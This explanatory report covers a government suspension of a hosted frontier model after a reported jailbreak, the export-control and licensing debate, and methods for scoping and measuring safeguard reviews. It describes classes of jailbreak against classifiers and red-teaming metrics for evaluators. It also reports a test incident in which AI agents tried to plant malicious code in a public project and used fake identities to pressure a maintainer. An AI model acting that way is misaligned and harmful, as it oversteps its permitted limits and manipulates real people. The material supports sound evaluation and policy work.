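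The Fable 5 letter cited two legal provisions, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first concerns military-intelligence users from a fixed set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter barred every foreign person, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second provision allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It looks like the better basis for such a broad order, though it leaves open whether letting someone use the model counts as exporting it.

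### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable 5 is a hosted model, so it runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and users send it requests and receive answers over the internet. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling in such a case: the weights, the model's outputs, or any access to the running model.

The law fits the model's weights best, since they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave the company's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. Some of those employees might be the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

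The regulations could plausibly cover a model's outputs, because they define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter named the models and did not mention any particular outputs. A ban on all foreign use is also much broader than a ban on dangerous answers. Rozenshtein argues that whether concern about outputs could justify the broader ban depends on how well Anthropic's filters work. On this theory, a safeguard review would be evidence in the legal case. If CAISI found that the classifiers reliably blocked dangerous answers, the argument for banning everything else would be much weaker.

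The theory based on access is the weakest, although it comes closest to what the order did. For someone inside the United States, the export rules apply only if technology or source code is "released" to a foreign person. BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

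The government could answer that rivals can copy a model through distillation, which Anthropic itself has warned about. If users can extract the technology this way, giving them access starts to look like a transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay points to a precedent in ordinary software that counts against this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country.

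In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out a broader defence of the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein also thought the legal framework plausible on its face, though he called the letter "standardless". Together, these arguments support applying the order to Anthropic's foreign engineers more strongly than they support applying it to its customers, who felt most of its effect.

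A court might have settled this, but Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which may leave the court little to decide. Another developer that received such a letter would face the same uncertainty. Ignoring the letter would risk criminal penalties, and a lawsuit could easily last longer than the model stayed at the frontier. The government can therefore use this power effectively even if a court would eventually reject it.

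Its effect on Americans may not last, however. Fable 5 went offline for them only because Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With a working nationality check, a developer could obey a similar letter and keep serving Americans.

### The release of GPT-5.6

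While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other in charge of science and technology policy, asked the company to start with a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Lutnick, who spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model.

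OpenAI had been planning an open launch but agreed to limit it, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 as a preview to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI said only that participation "has been shared with the government". It also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It had accepted the limit as the best path to a wide release within weeks, and it said that officials supported its plans as long as further testing raised no concerns.

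CAISI did that testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had given the company the "green light". OpenAI launched publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. A White House official disputed that the administration had given a green light, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies."

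This seems correct as a statement of law. The Commerce Department is not reported to have sent OpenAI a letter, and nothing in the executive order obliged the company to wait. But what happened looks much more like the source's account. OpenAI gave up its planned launch because officials asked it to, made the wider release depend on the results of their tests, and launched once the tests were over. If Lutnick did want every relevant agency to approve the model, then at least one cabinet member was treating government approval as a requirement.

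### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics with quite different politics have concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called the voluntary programme a de facto licensing regime. It mainly complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. The administration did not seem able to say what precautions would make it comfortable with a broad release. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) similarly objected in August that outsiders would not know what criteria the government used.

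The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the fullest version of the charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. OpenAI did not need an explicit threat, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank worries most that an administration could secretly abuse this power by delaying one company's model while letting a competitor's through, or by demanding changes to what a model says about politics. It presents these as possibilities, not as things that have happened, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

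The R Street Institute argues that all software has flaws that need patching, and that the Fable 5 case raises the question of whether the government can now shut down a model whenever someone reports a flaw.

There is also a good case against writing safeguard standards into law, and part of it comes from the critics' own evidence. If nobody yet knows which safeguards are good enough for a model of this kind, Congress would be guessing. Officials who work case by case can adjust as they learn. They let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 was still under review, and GPT-5.6 went from preview to public launch in under two weeks. A statutory licensing process with applications and appeals might have taken much longer.

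Developers also cooperated before there was any threat. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first testing agreements in 2024, and OpenAI was working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the Fable 5 order, according to Axios' source. The formal consequences of staying out are modest, and are lost opportunities rather than punishments. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise that a company that stays out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner. They call the American approach "comparatively light-touch".

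Voluntary testing may also produce better evidence. Reviewers can test safeguards much more thoroughly when the developer explains how they work and provides unprotected versions of the model. A company has less reason to do so if the results could take its product off the market. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* supports binding rules but warns that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement.

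This argument depends on keeping testers separate from enforcers, and Kessler made that separation less clear when he answered questions about the Fable 5 order by pointing to CAISI. A developer's lawyers would now have to consider that anything shown to CAISI might reach BIS. The case for flexibility is a good reason not to fix the technical standard in law, but it doesn't justify denying a company written reasons or a chance to appeal, since officials could provide both without knowing exactly how strong a classifier must be.

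The charge fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. For 18 days Anthropic literally needed a licence, although only for foreign users and under an old power used in a new way. OpenAI received a request that it had strong commercial reasons to accept. Neither case shows that every later model has needed the government's approval. Ropes & Gray had predicted something in between, in which most companies join a voluntary scheme and it gradually becomes the standard expected of all of them.

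The companies may be willing to take part out of self-interest. Just Security's essay on the order argues that leading developers can benefit from a private arrangement with the White House because they help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, while smaller competitors are excluded. If so, the arrangement could be bad for everyone outside it even though the companies joined willingly.

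### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals would replace this arrangement with law. The Remote Access Security Act would make it clearer that export controls can cover remote use, but it would not by itself require a technical finding before the government acts. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in 2026, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. The center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further by banning artificial superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that calls for kill switches leave unclear who would use them, what they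 would shut off and when that would be justified.

The Atlantic Council has the most specific plan for CAISI. CAISI would lead the reviews, CISA would contribute threat data, and BIS could restrict a model only on a written finding from CAISI. An emergency order would require the executive branch to find broad and ongoing harm and inform congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Public criteria would distinguish a bug the developer can patch from a national security emergency.

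This plan would give a safeguard review legal weight that it now lacks. In the Fable 5 case the time limit would have changed little, because the government lifted its order after 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have challenged the evidence from Amazon's jailbreak directly, and CAISI would have had to judge how serious the jailbreak was before the model went offline. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that CAISI would have to grow to do this work. To keep companies candid, it suggests that review thresholds should not depend on what they volunteer.

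Both developers that went through these reviews have supported compulsory review in some form. Days before the Fable 5 order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, provided there is protection against political favouritism. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

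### The European Commission's powers

In the European Union, a developer can't simply decline a review, because the AI Act is a statute that binds any company offering a general-purpose model there. Under it, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

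Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, to check whether the provider is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. It can fine a provider that refuses access. Article 93 allows the Commission to require changes, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The American government has no comparable power to make a developer submit to testing. It can threaten to cut off foreign users, and a company may agree to testing to avoid that.

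In the EU, too, a provider can put a model on the market without the Commission's approval, although it must meet the Act's requirements and report serious incidents. The Commission's powers are therefore most useful once a model is in use, as Fable 5 was when Amazon found its jailbreak. Europe's nearest equivalent to CAISI for testing before release is still UK AISI, which is outside the EU and also depends on developers' consent. Levi and colleagues consider UK AISI's role more institutionalised than CAISI's.

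## Setting the scope and getting access

Before testing starts, the reviewers and the developer must agree on what the reviewers will attack and what they will get to see. Those choices limit what the reviewers can conclude. If they spend two weeks attacking a cyber classifier as an amateur would and fail to get past it, they have learned little about whether it would stop professional criminals and nothing about safeguards against biological misuse.

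The most useful public guide to planning is UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is enough. UK AISI wrote it for developers, but a government reviewer can use the first two steps to outline the scope of a review. A rule in the usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent that use. UK AISI says the requirement should also name the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions the developer makes.

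### The harm, the attacker and the layers

UK AISI has concentrated its misuse testing on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse, because the harm from these could be especially large. One review can cover all three, but it will need different testers for them. Testers can run attack code against a practice network, but nobody can safely try out instructions for a pathogen, so biologists have to judge how much an answer would help an attacker. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of guidelines for developers, covers chemical and biological misuse in one appendix and cyber misuse in another.

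Cyber is the natural choice for a review if the main concern is an attack in the near future, since many criminals already make a living by breaking into computers. Biology is a strong candidate because a single successful attack could kill a great many people, and that harm could not be undone. Chemical misuse is usually grouped with biological misuse, and CAISI has one team for both.

Even a harm category like "cyber" is too broad to test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose six authors are from UK AISI, uses the example of an invented developer. The paper narrows the harm to a specific pathway, such as writing a computer virus. Experts then write a set of harmful requests to represent that pathway. If the set leaves out a step that attackers need, the review has no evidence about that step.

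The scope also has to specify the attacker. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, who works at the attack for more than two weeks. There are probably far more novices than experts, a model can supply the knowledge novices lack, and safeguards have a fair chance of stopping them.

A skilled criminal is a better choice of attacker than a less skilled one when reviewing a model like Fable 5, whose underlying abilities could speed up even experts. Skilled criminals need less help from the model but can do more with it. Anthropic distinguishes skill at hacking from skill at manipulating language models, and a scope should specify both, because a veteran hacker may be a beginner at jailbreaking.

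States are the hardest attackers to plan for. An intelligence service can keep a team working on the problem for months, and it might steal the model and run it without a classifier. UK AISI's guidance excludes protection against theft from a safeguard evaluation, so a review that names a state as the attacker covers only a state that gets access as a customer. Tests that assumed a novice attacker would have done little to address the Commerce Department's reported fear that foreign military intelligence would use the model.

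Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be more competent on average than any kind of attacker they stand in for, at least as well resourced, and properly motivated. Real attackers should then do no better than the testers did.

The last choice is how much of the system to test. UK AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which stop a user from getting harmful answers, from access safeguards, which keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other protections effective over time. Fable 5 has classifiers, trained refusals, access controls and monitoring of past use. Testing one classifier is quick and identifies what engineers need to fix, while testing the whole system shows what an attacker could achieve. End-to-end testing found the configuration faults in OpenAI's product.

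Account bans complicate a test of the whole system. If the developer keeps banning testers, they spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results become erratic. If it switches bans off, the system looks weaker than it is. Clymer and colleagues solve this by testing bans separately. In the main test nobody loses an account, but the developer tells testers each time they would have lost one and adds a time penalty to their score. A different team estimates how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, using expert judgement for methods that would be illegal to try.

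Suppose a tester needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak and would have lost four accounts along the way. If a second team finds that replacing each account takes five hours, the estimate for a real attacker rises to 50 hours.

### The line the safeguards should hold

A requirement to "prevent cyberattacks" is too vague for a tester to judge whether a particular answer is a failure. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published much more specific criteria, which sort cyber requests into four categories.

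Prohibited use covers things that help attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers are meant to block all of it. High-risk dual use covers work such as breaking into a network or writing code to exploit a flaw, which security professionals do every day with permission and criminals do without it. The request may look the same in both cases, differing only in who is asking and who authorised the work. Anthropic blocks these requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

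Low-risk dual use, which leans towards defence, includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large share. Benign use is ordinary defensive and technical work, such as debugging, fixing known flaws, reading system logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. The classifiers are not meant to block benign use, though they sometimes do.

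These blocks come from the safety margin, which overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use and includes some benign requests. The margin separates the point where blocking starts from the point where real danger starts, and a tester has to know which of the two an answer has crossed.

Three sample requests show the difference.

| Request | Category | If the model answers | If the classifier blocks |
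|---|---|---|---|
| Fix this known bug in our booking page | Benign | Correct | False positive |
| Search our code for security holes | Low-risk if other models could find the holes, high-risk if they could not | Acceptable if low-risk, a failure if high-risk | Safety margin if low-risk, correct if high-risk |
| Write ransomware to lock a hospital's files | Prohibited | Failure | Correct |

A tester needs no special knowledge to judge the booking page or the ransomware. The search for security holes is much harder to judge, because the right result depends on what other models can do. By spring, several models may be able to find a hole that only Fable 5 can find this month, so the tester needs a dated list of models to compare with Fable 5. Anthropic intends the classifier to block some clearly low-risk requests and allow others, so a single result can't show whether it is working as intended.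 The tester would have to compare the overall block rate with a target rate, which Anthropic has not published.

Amazon's finding shows how much can depend on this. If weaker models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, the searches were low-risk and stayed inside the safety margin. But Fable 5 also wrote one exploit, and Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, so the classifiers are supposed to block it. Weaker models could write the same code, which is a good argument that the answer did little harm but doesn't show that the classifier worked. A tester who had the four categories could have recorded both that the safeguard failed at its stated task and that an attacker gained little. Anthropic published the categories only after the dispute and says they may change, so the ones it was using on 12 June may have been slightly different.

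The line also determines what testers should ignore. The cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware, cheating in games or cryptocurrency theft, although other classifiers block some of these. Anthropic doesn't count it as a cyber failure if someone gets the model to reveal its system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, because Anthropic publishes those instructions.

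In all these cases the developer defined what counted as misuse, and UK AISI's biological testing at OpenAI also used the company's own definition. This is practical, because a company can hardly train a classifier to meet a standard it has never seen. But the result then shows only that the safeguards meet the company's own standard, which a government may think is wrong. Reviewers can test against the developer's definition and record any objection to it separately, so that nobody mistakes a policy disagreement for a broken classifier.

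### One reported jailbreak or an open search

Reviewers can examine a single reported jailbreak or look for any that work. In a narrow review, they repeat the reported technique, try close variations on it and, once the developer has made a repair, measure how often it still succeeds. A few people can do this in days and produce a clear number, such as Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for Amazon's technique. That figure does not measure whether other techniques still work.

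For a narrow review, reviewers need the original prompts and answers, because nobody can reliably reproduce a jailbreak from a spoken description like the one Anthropic says it first received.

An open search that finds no jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. It shows only that these testers, with this access, found nothing in a given number of hours. That can still be valuable, because if skilled testers with inside help need weeks to break a system, most criminals will probably try something easier.

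Reviewers also need to know which kinds of jailbreak to look for. Anthropic divides jailbreaks into minor ones, which reach only into the safety margin or slightly beyond it, narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones. Amazon's technique was not universal, according to Anthropic, so it is consistent with the bug bounty finding no universal jailbreak before launch. A team looking for universal jailbreaks might well have found a similar technique and set it aside. If the government would restrict a model over a narrow jailbreak, reviewers have to look for narrow ones too.

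Only an open search could support a judgment as broad as the one Anthropic attributes to CAISI, and neither organization has said whether CAISI carried one out. A review before a model is restored will tend to be narrow, because everyone wants to know whether the developer has fixed the reported problem. It is better for reviewers to check that problem first, since they can do so quickly, and spend the remaining time on an open search.

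### What the testers need to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals, such as how the classifiers responded or the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access opens up everything, including the model's internal calculations and the classifiers as separate systems. Testers also receive more information at each level, including about safeguards. The minimum is a list of the protections and their known weaknesses. The next level adds blocking thresholds, accuracy figures and design details, and the fullest adds direct access to the classifiers and the data used to train refusals.

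These levels were designed for capability evaluations and don't suit safeguard reviews well. Charnock and colleagues count access to a helpful-only model, which has no trained refusals, as black-box access because the tester still only sends requests and reads answers. A reviewer who asks for "black-box access" could therefore get either the public product or a helpful-only model. Listing each item by name is safer.

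Anthropic's account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI in 2025 provides a good list of the access testers need. It begins with early prototypes of the safeguards, which let testers find weaknesses while engineers can still easily redesign the system. Without them, testers first see a defence when attackers do. But a prototype may differ from what users eventually get, so the release configuration needs its own test.

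Versions of the model with different layers of protection switched off also help testers see which layer stopped an attack. Without them, a tester whose attack fails can't easily tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked it, and may miss a weak layer behind a strong one. OpenAI gave UK AISI such versions, including custom configurations based on what the testers had already found.

Testers can compare a model's answers with those of a helpful-only version, which has no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only version gives. Without that version, testers would have to guess why a jailbroken model gave a vague answer about a weapon. If the helpful-only version answers the same question precisely, the safeguards limited the jailbroken model's answer, but if its answer is just as vague, the model lacks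 the knowledge.

Anthropic also gave the testers live classifier scores. An ordinary user sees only whether the system blocked a request, but a score shows whether the attempt came close to getting through, so testers can drop hopeless approaches early. OpenAI provided the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which is more informative than a score. Without either, testers need many more attempts to learn the same thing.

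Design documents, internal safeguard reports and lists of known vulnerabilities help testers choose where to look. Without them, a team may spend half its time rediscovering faults the developer has already recorded. Content policies matter even more because they define which answers are prohibited. Without that information, a tester can collect hundreds of answers and still not know which are failures. Anthropic shared specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers.

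Testers also need to talk to company staff. Anthropic had daily contact with the government teams at critical stages. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, had already asked for regular technical discussions with staff, a helpful-only model, and safeguards that testers could turn on and off. A year later, UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

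Inside help partly makes up for the testers' disadvantage against real attackers. A government team has a few people and a few weeks, while thousands of attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. There is also a case for giving testers less help. Real attackers don't get it, so a test from an ordinary account is more realistic, and it is easier to explain to the public. The reviewers should record which help each finding needed and, where possible, repeat the attack without it.

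The time available limits what evaluators can test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about one week, according to Charnock and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access any outside tester had to GPT-5 was between two and three weeks, and that the fullest access included a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues think that three weeks or less usually leaves no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. If testing takes longer, though, the developer may change the model while the testers are still working on an old version.

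When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it would give government partners expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the evaluators and computing power for their tests. It did not say how many days early that access would begin, or which of the items above it would provide.

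### What the developer risks

Each item that helps a tester could also help a thief or an attacker. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates these dangers for different kinds of access. The report comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, and had Google's support. It covers private evaluators, not governments, but much of the access is the same.

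Developers fear the theft of a model's weights most, and Hurel and colleagues rate that risk as high where outsiders can read the model's internals. Safeguard testers seldom need that access because they can send requests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Someone could still copy the model through distillation, a risk Hurel and colleagues rate as medium.

The results of a safeguard review are often the bigger danger, because attackers could use a file of working jailbreaks. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. CAISI faces this risk because it has agreements with five competing developers.

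Leaks through outsiders do happen. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release, through access the company had given a contractor.

The most serious known incident at a government tester happened in late July 2026, when UK AISI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off and internet access allowed. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions that UK AISI counted.

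UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had stolen or leaked anything. The institute had used its normal test setup, and it admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. This was a capability evaluation, but safeguard reviewers use the same unprotected models, so their plans have to allow for the model's own actions as well as for dishonest or careless people. Two months earlier, Hurel and colleagues had mentioned misbehaving models but concentrated on risks from people.

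UK AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. Because some agents had been given misleading instructions, it is adding checks that every task can be solved by the intended route. *Updates on AISI's work* lists an October post on further security changes and remaining work.

Most of the other protections are ordinary computer security. Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting testers, giving each only the access the task requires, logging what they do and closing their accounts automatically at the end. Contracts can require testers to destroy data, report breaches and tell the developer about dangerous findings within a set number of hours. For the most sensitive documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest reading rooms on the developer's premises. These measures take staff time on both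 sides, but they seem better than withholding access, since reviewers who can't see the classifier scores or the content policy may miss the faults they were meant to find.

### A sample scope statement

The developer, model and figures in this example are invented. The review follows a reported jailbreak of a model that the developer has withdrawn and wants to restore.

| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
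| Purpose | Find out whether the reported jailbreak still works after the repair, and search for others. |
| System | Larkspur 3, with the model, classifiers and settings that Larkspur AI plans to restore. A list of exact versions is attached. |
| Harm | Cyberattacks on company and hospital networks. Biological and chemical misuse are outside this review. |
| Attacker | A criminal with several years of hacking experience, no special skill at jailbreaking, $30,000 and one month, who signs up as an ordinary customer. Theft of the model is outside this review. |
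| Layers | Trained refusals and classifiers together. Larkspur turns account bans off and tells testers whenever it would have banned them. A separate team times how long it takes to get past the identity checks. |
| Line | The safeguards must block prohibited and high-risk requests, as Larkspur's attached policy defines them. Testers record what happens to low-risk requests but do not count the answers as failures. The policy names three other models for comparison. |
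| Failure | An answer to a prohibited or high-risk request that two graders independently rate at least half as useful as the helpful-only model's answer. |
| Method | Days 1 to 4: the reported jailbreak and close variations. Days 5 to 20: an open search for narrow and universal jailbreaks. |
| Access | The full system, the same system with each layer switched off in turn, a helpful-only model, live classifier scores, design documents, known vulnerabilities and the original jailbreak report. Larkspur's engineers join a daily call. |
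| Security | Named testers work on monitored machines without open internet access. Their accounts close on day 21. Both sides encrypt working jailbreaks, and testers report serious ones to Larkspur within 24 hours. |
| Conclusions | The report may state how often the reported jailbreak worked, what else the testers found, and how much time and inside help they needed. It may not state that no other jailbreak exists. |

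## Testing the classifiers and reading the numbers

A classifier's 99% block rate on harmful requests means little unless the reader knows which requests the testers sent, how many they sent and whether anyone tried to evade the classifier. For example, SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that Fable 5's safeguards at launch blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them, but that an automated attacker that did try completed 5.4% of its tasks.

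### Detection rate, false positive rate and expert time

The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards block. If testers send 200 harmful requests and the safeguards block 190, the detection rate is 95%. Developers often report the other 5%, which they call the attack success rate.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. People can easily confuse it with the share of blocks that are mistakes, which can be close to 100% even when the false positive rate is 1%. A classifier that blocked everything would have a perfect detection rate, so neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate means much without the other.

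Expert time to first universal jailbreak is the number of hours that skilled testers work before they find one. It measures how much effort an attacker needs. A detection rate doesn't measure this, because a classifier may stop nearly everything until someone finds a universal jailbreak and very little afterwards.

### Fixed sets of harmful requests

In the simplest test, testers write a list of harmful requests, send each one and count the answers that should have been blocked. Anyone can rerun the same list on the next version, which makes it good for noticing that a safeguard has got worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports such a test in seven languages, covering 16 areas of the company's usage policy. The model responded harmlessly to 96.94% of the harmful requests through the API, the interface that programmers use, and to 98.51% in Anthropic's own app, where standing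 instructions also guide it. Much of the list is unrelated to hacking, so the result is weak evidence of how well the cyber classifiers work.

To show with 95% confidence that a classifier blocks more than 99% of harmful requests, a tester needs to see it block 299 in a row. A classifier that blocks exactly 99% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of blocking n requests in a row, and the run must be long enough to bring that chance below 5%. The chance is just over 5% for 298 requests and just under 5% for 299.

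If a classifier blocks all 100 requests in a test, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its block rate is at least about 97%. Showing a rate of at least 99% takes 299 requests with no failures, or 473 with one. CyberScoop gave a figure of 99.9% for the block on Amazon's technique. To show that rate, a tester would need 2,995 requests without a failure.

This arithmetic assumes that every request has the same chance of getting through, that one result doesn't affect another, that the graders make no mistakes, and that the testers drew requests at random from the kind of request the claim covers. Real tests usually break at least one of these assumptions. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. Even if all 410 attempts were independent, three failures would mean the result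 supports only a claim that the true rate is above roughly 98%.

The 410 ExploitBench attempts were almost certainly not independent. The benchmark contains 41 flaws, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, so there were apparently ten attempts at each. A classifier that recognises one attempt at a flaw will probably recognise the other nine, which makes the effective sample size closer to 41 than to 410. The classifiers also took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt, and the count of flagged attempts doesn't show how much of the work the model had already done by then.

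Attackers violate the assumption that requests are sampled at random, because they drop the requests that fail and build on the ones that nearly work. A fixed set of test requests can therefore show how a classifier handles requests from people who simply ask for something harmful, but not from people who adapt.

### Expert red-teaming under a time limit

Human experts adapt as they test, and a fixed list of plainly worded requests would have missed most of what they found in 2025. CAISI and UK AISI attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which later became the basis for Fable 5's cyber classifiers. The table lists the general types of weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI reported from the two bodies' tests, and what each company changed.

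| System | Class of weakness | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | False context that made a classifier trust harmful text | Patched |
| Anthropic's classifiers | A universal jailbreak that hid whole exchanges from detection | Safeguards restructured |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Harmful requests in disguised form | Detection improved to recognise disguised content |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Harmful material broken into harmless-looking parts | Filters adjusted to cover the blind spots |
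| OpenAI's biological safeguards | Universal jailbreaks of the monitoring system | Monitors improved and measured against those jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | Gaps in product configuration that bypassed moderation | Configuration corrected |
| ChatGPT Agent | Two software flaws, combined with hijacking of the agent | Fixed within one business day |

The attacks on Anthropic's classifiers mostly exploited the gap between what the classifier could recognise and what the model could understand. This gap can grow as models improve. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that a more capable model may be easier to attack if the attacker can communicate with it in a way that a weaker monitoring model can't follow. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted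 attacks. Its testers attribute the improvements they have seen mainly to the effort companies put into defences.

The report's best-known figure compares two unnamed models released six months apart. Testers got past the first model's biological safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as much expert effort, and they had to invent a new attack. Once jailbroken, the first model complied with 98% of harmful requests and the second with 89%, so the stronger safeguards made a jailbreak much harder to find but only slightly less effective.

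The 40-fold difference concerns one pair of models and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. In another comparison, the same model's safeguards lasted five hours against biological requests and 10 minutes against others. The safeguards on two recent models from different companies lasted 30 minutes and five hours against the same category of request. Averaging these results would hide the weak spots, where an attacker would start. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

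Expert time is also "a pretty rough metric", as Xander Davies puts it in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his UK AISI team's work. He says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. If the testers improve between one model and the next, the time they take on the second model understates how much the defences have improved. A team may also finish quickly because its first guess was lucky, or slowly because it is new to the product. The report adds that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answers were accurate or that a novice could have used them.

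If a team finds no universal jailbreak within its 40-hour limit, reviewers should report the time needed to find one as "more than 40 hours for this team", since it could be 41 hours or 4,000.

### Automated search

A classifier that blocks 99% of harmful attempts protects well against someone who tries once, but much less well against software that can try far more often than a person can. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. After 299 attempts, it is 95%.

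In practice the tries aren't independent. A prompt that failed once will often fail again, and the developer may ban the account long before the hundredth attempt, but the attacker also learns from each failure and changes the next attempt. A serious cyberattack also takes many steps. If it needs five answers and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all five on the first try is one in ten billion. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because it gets all five through together.

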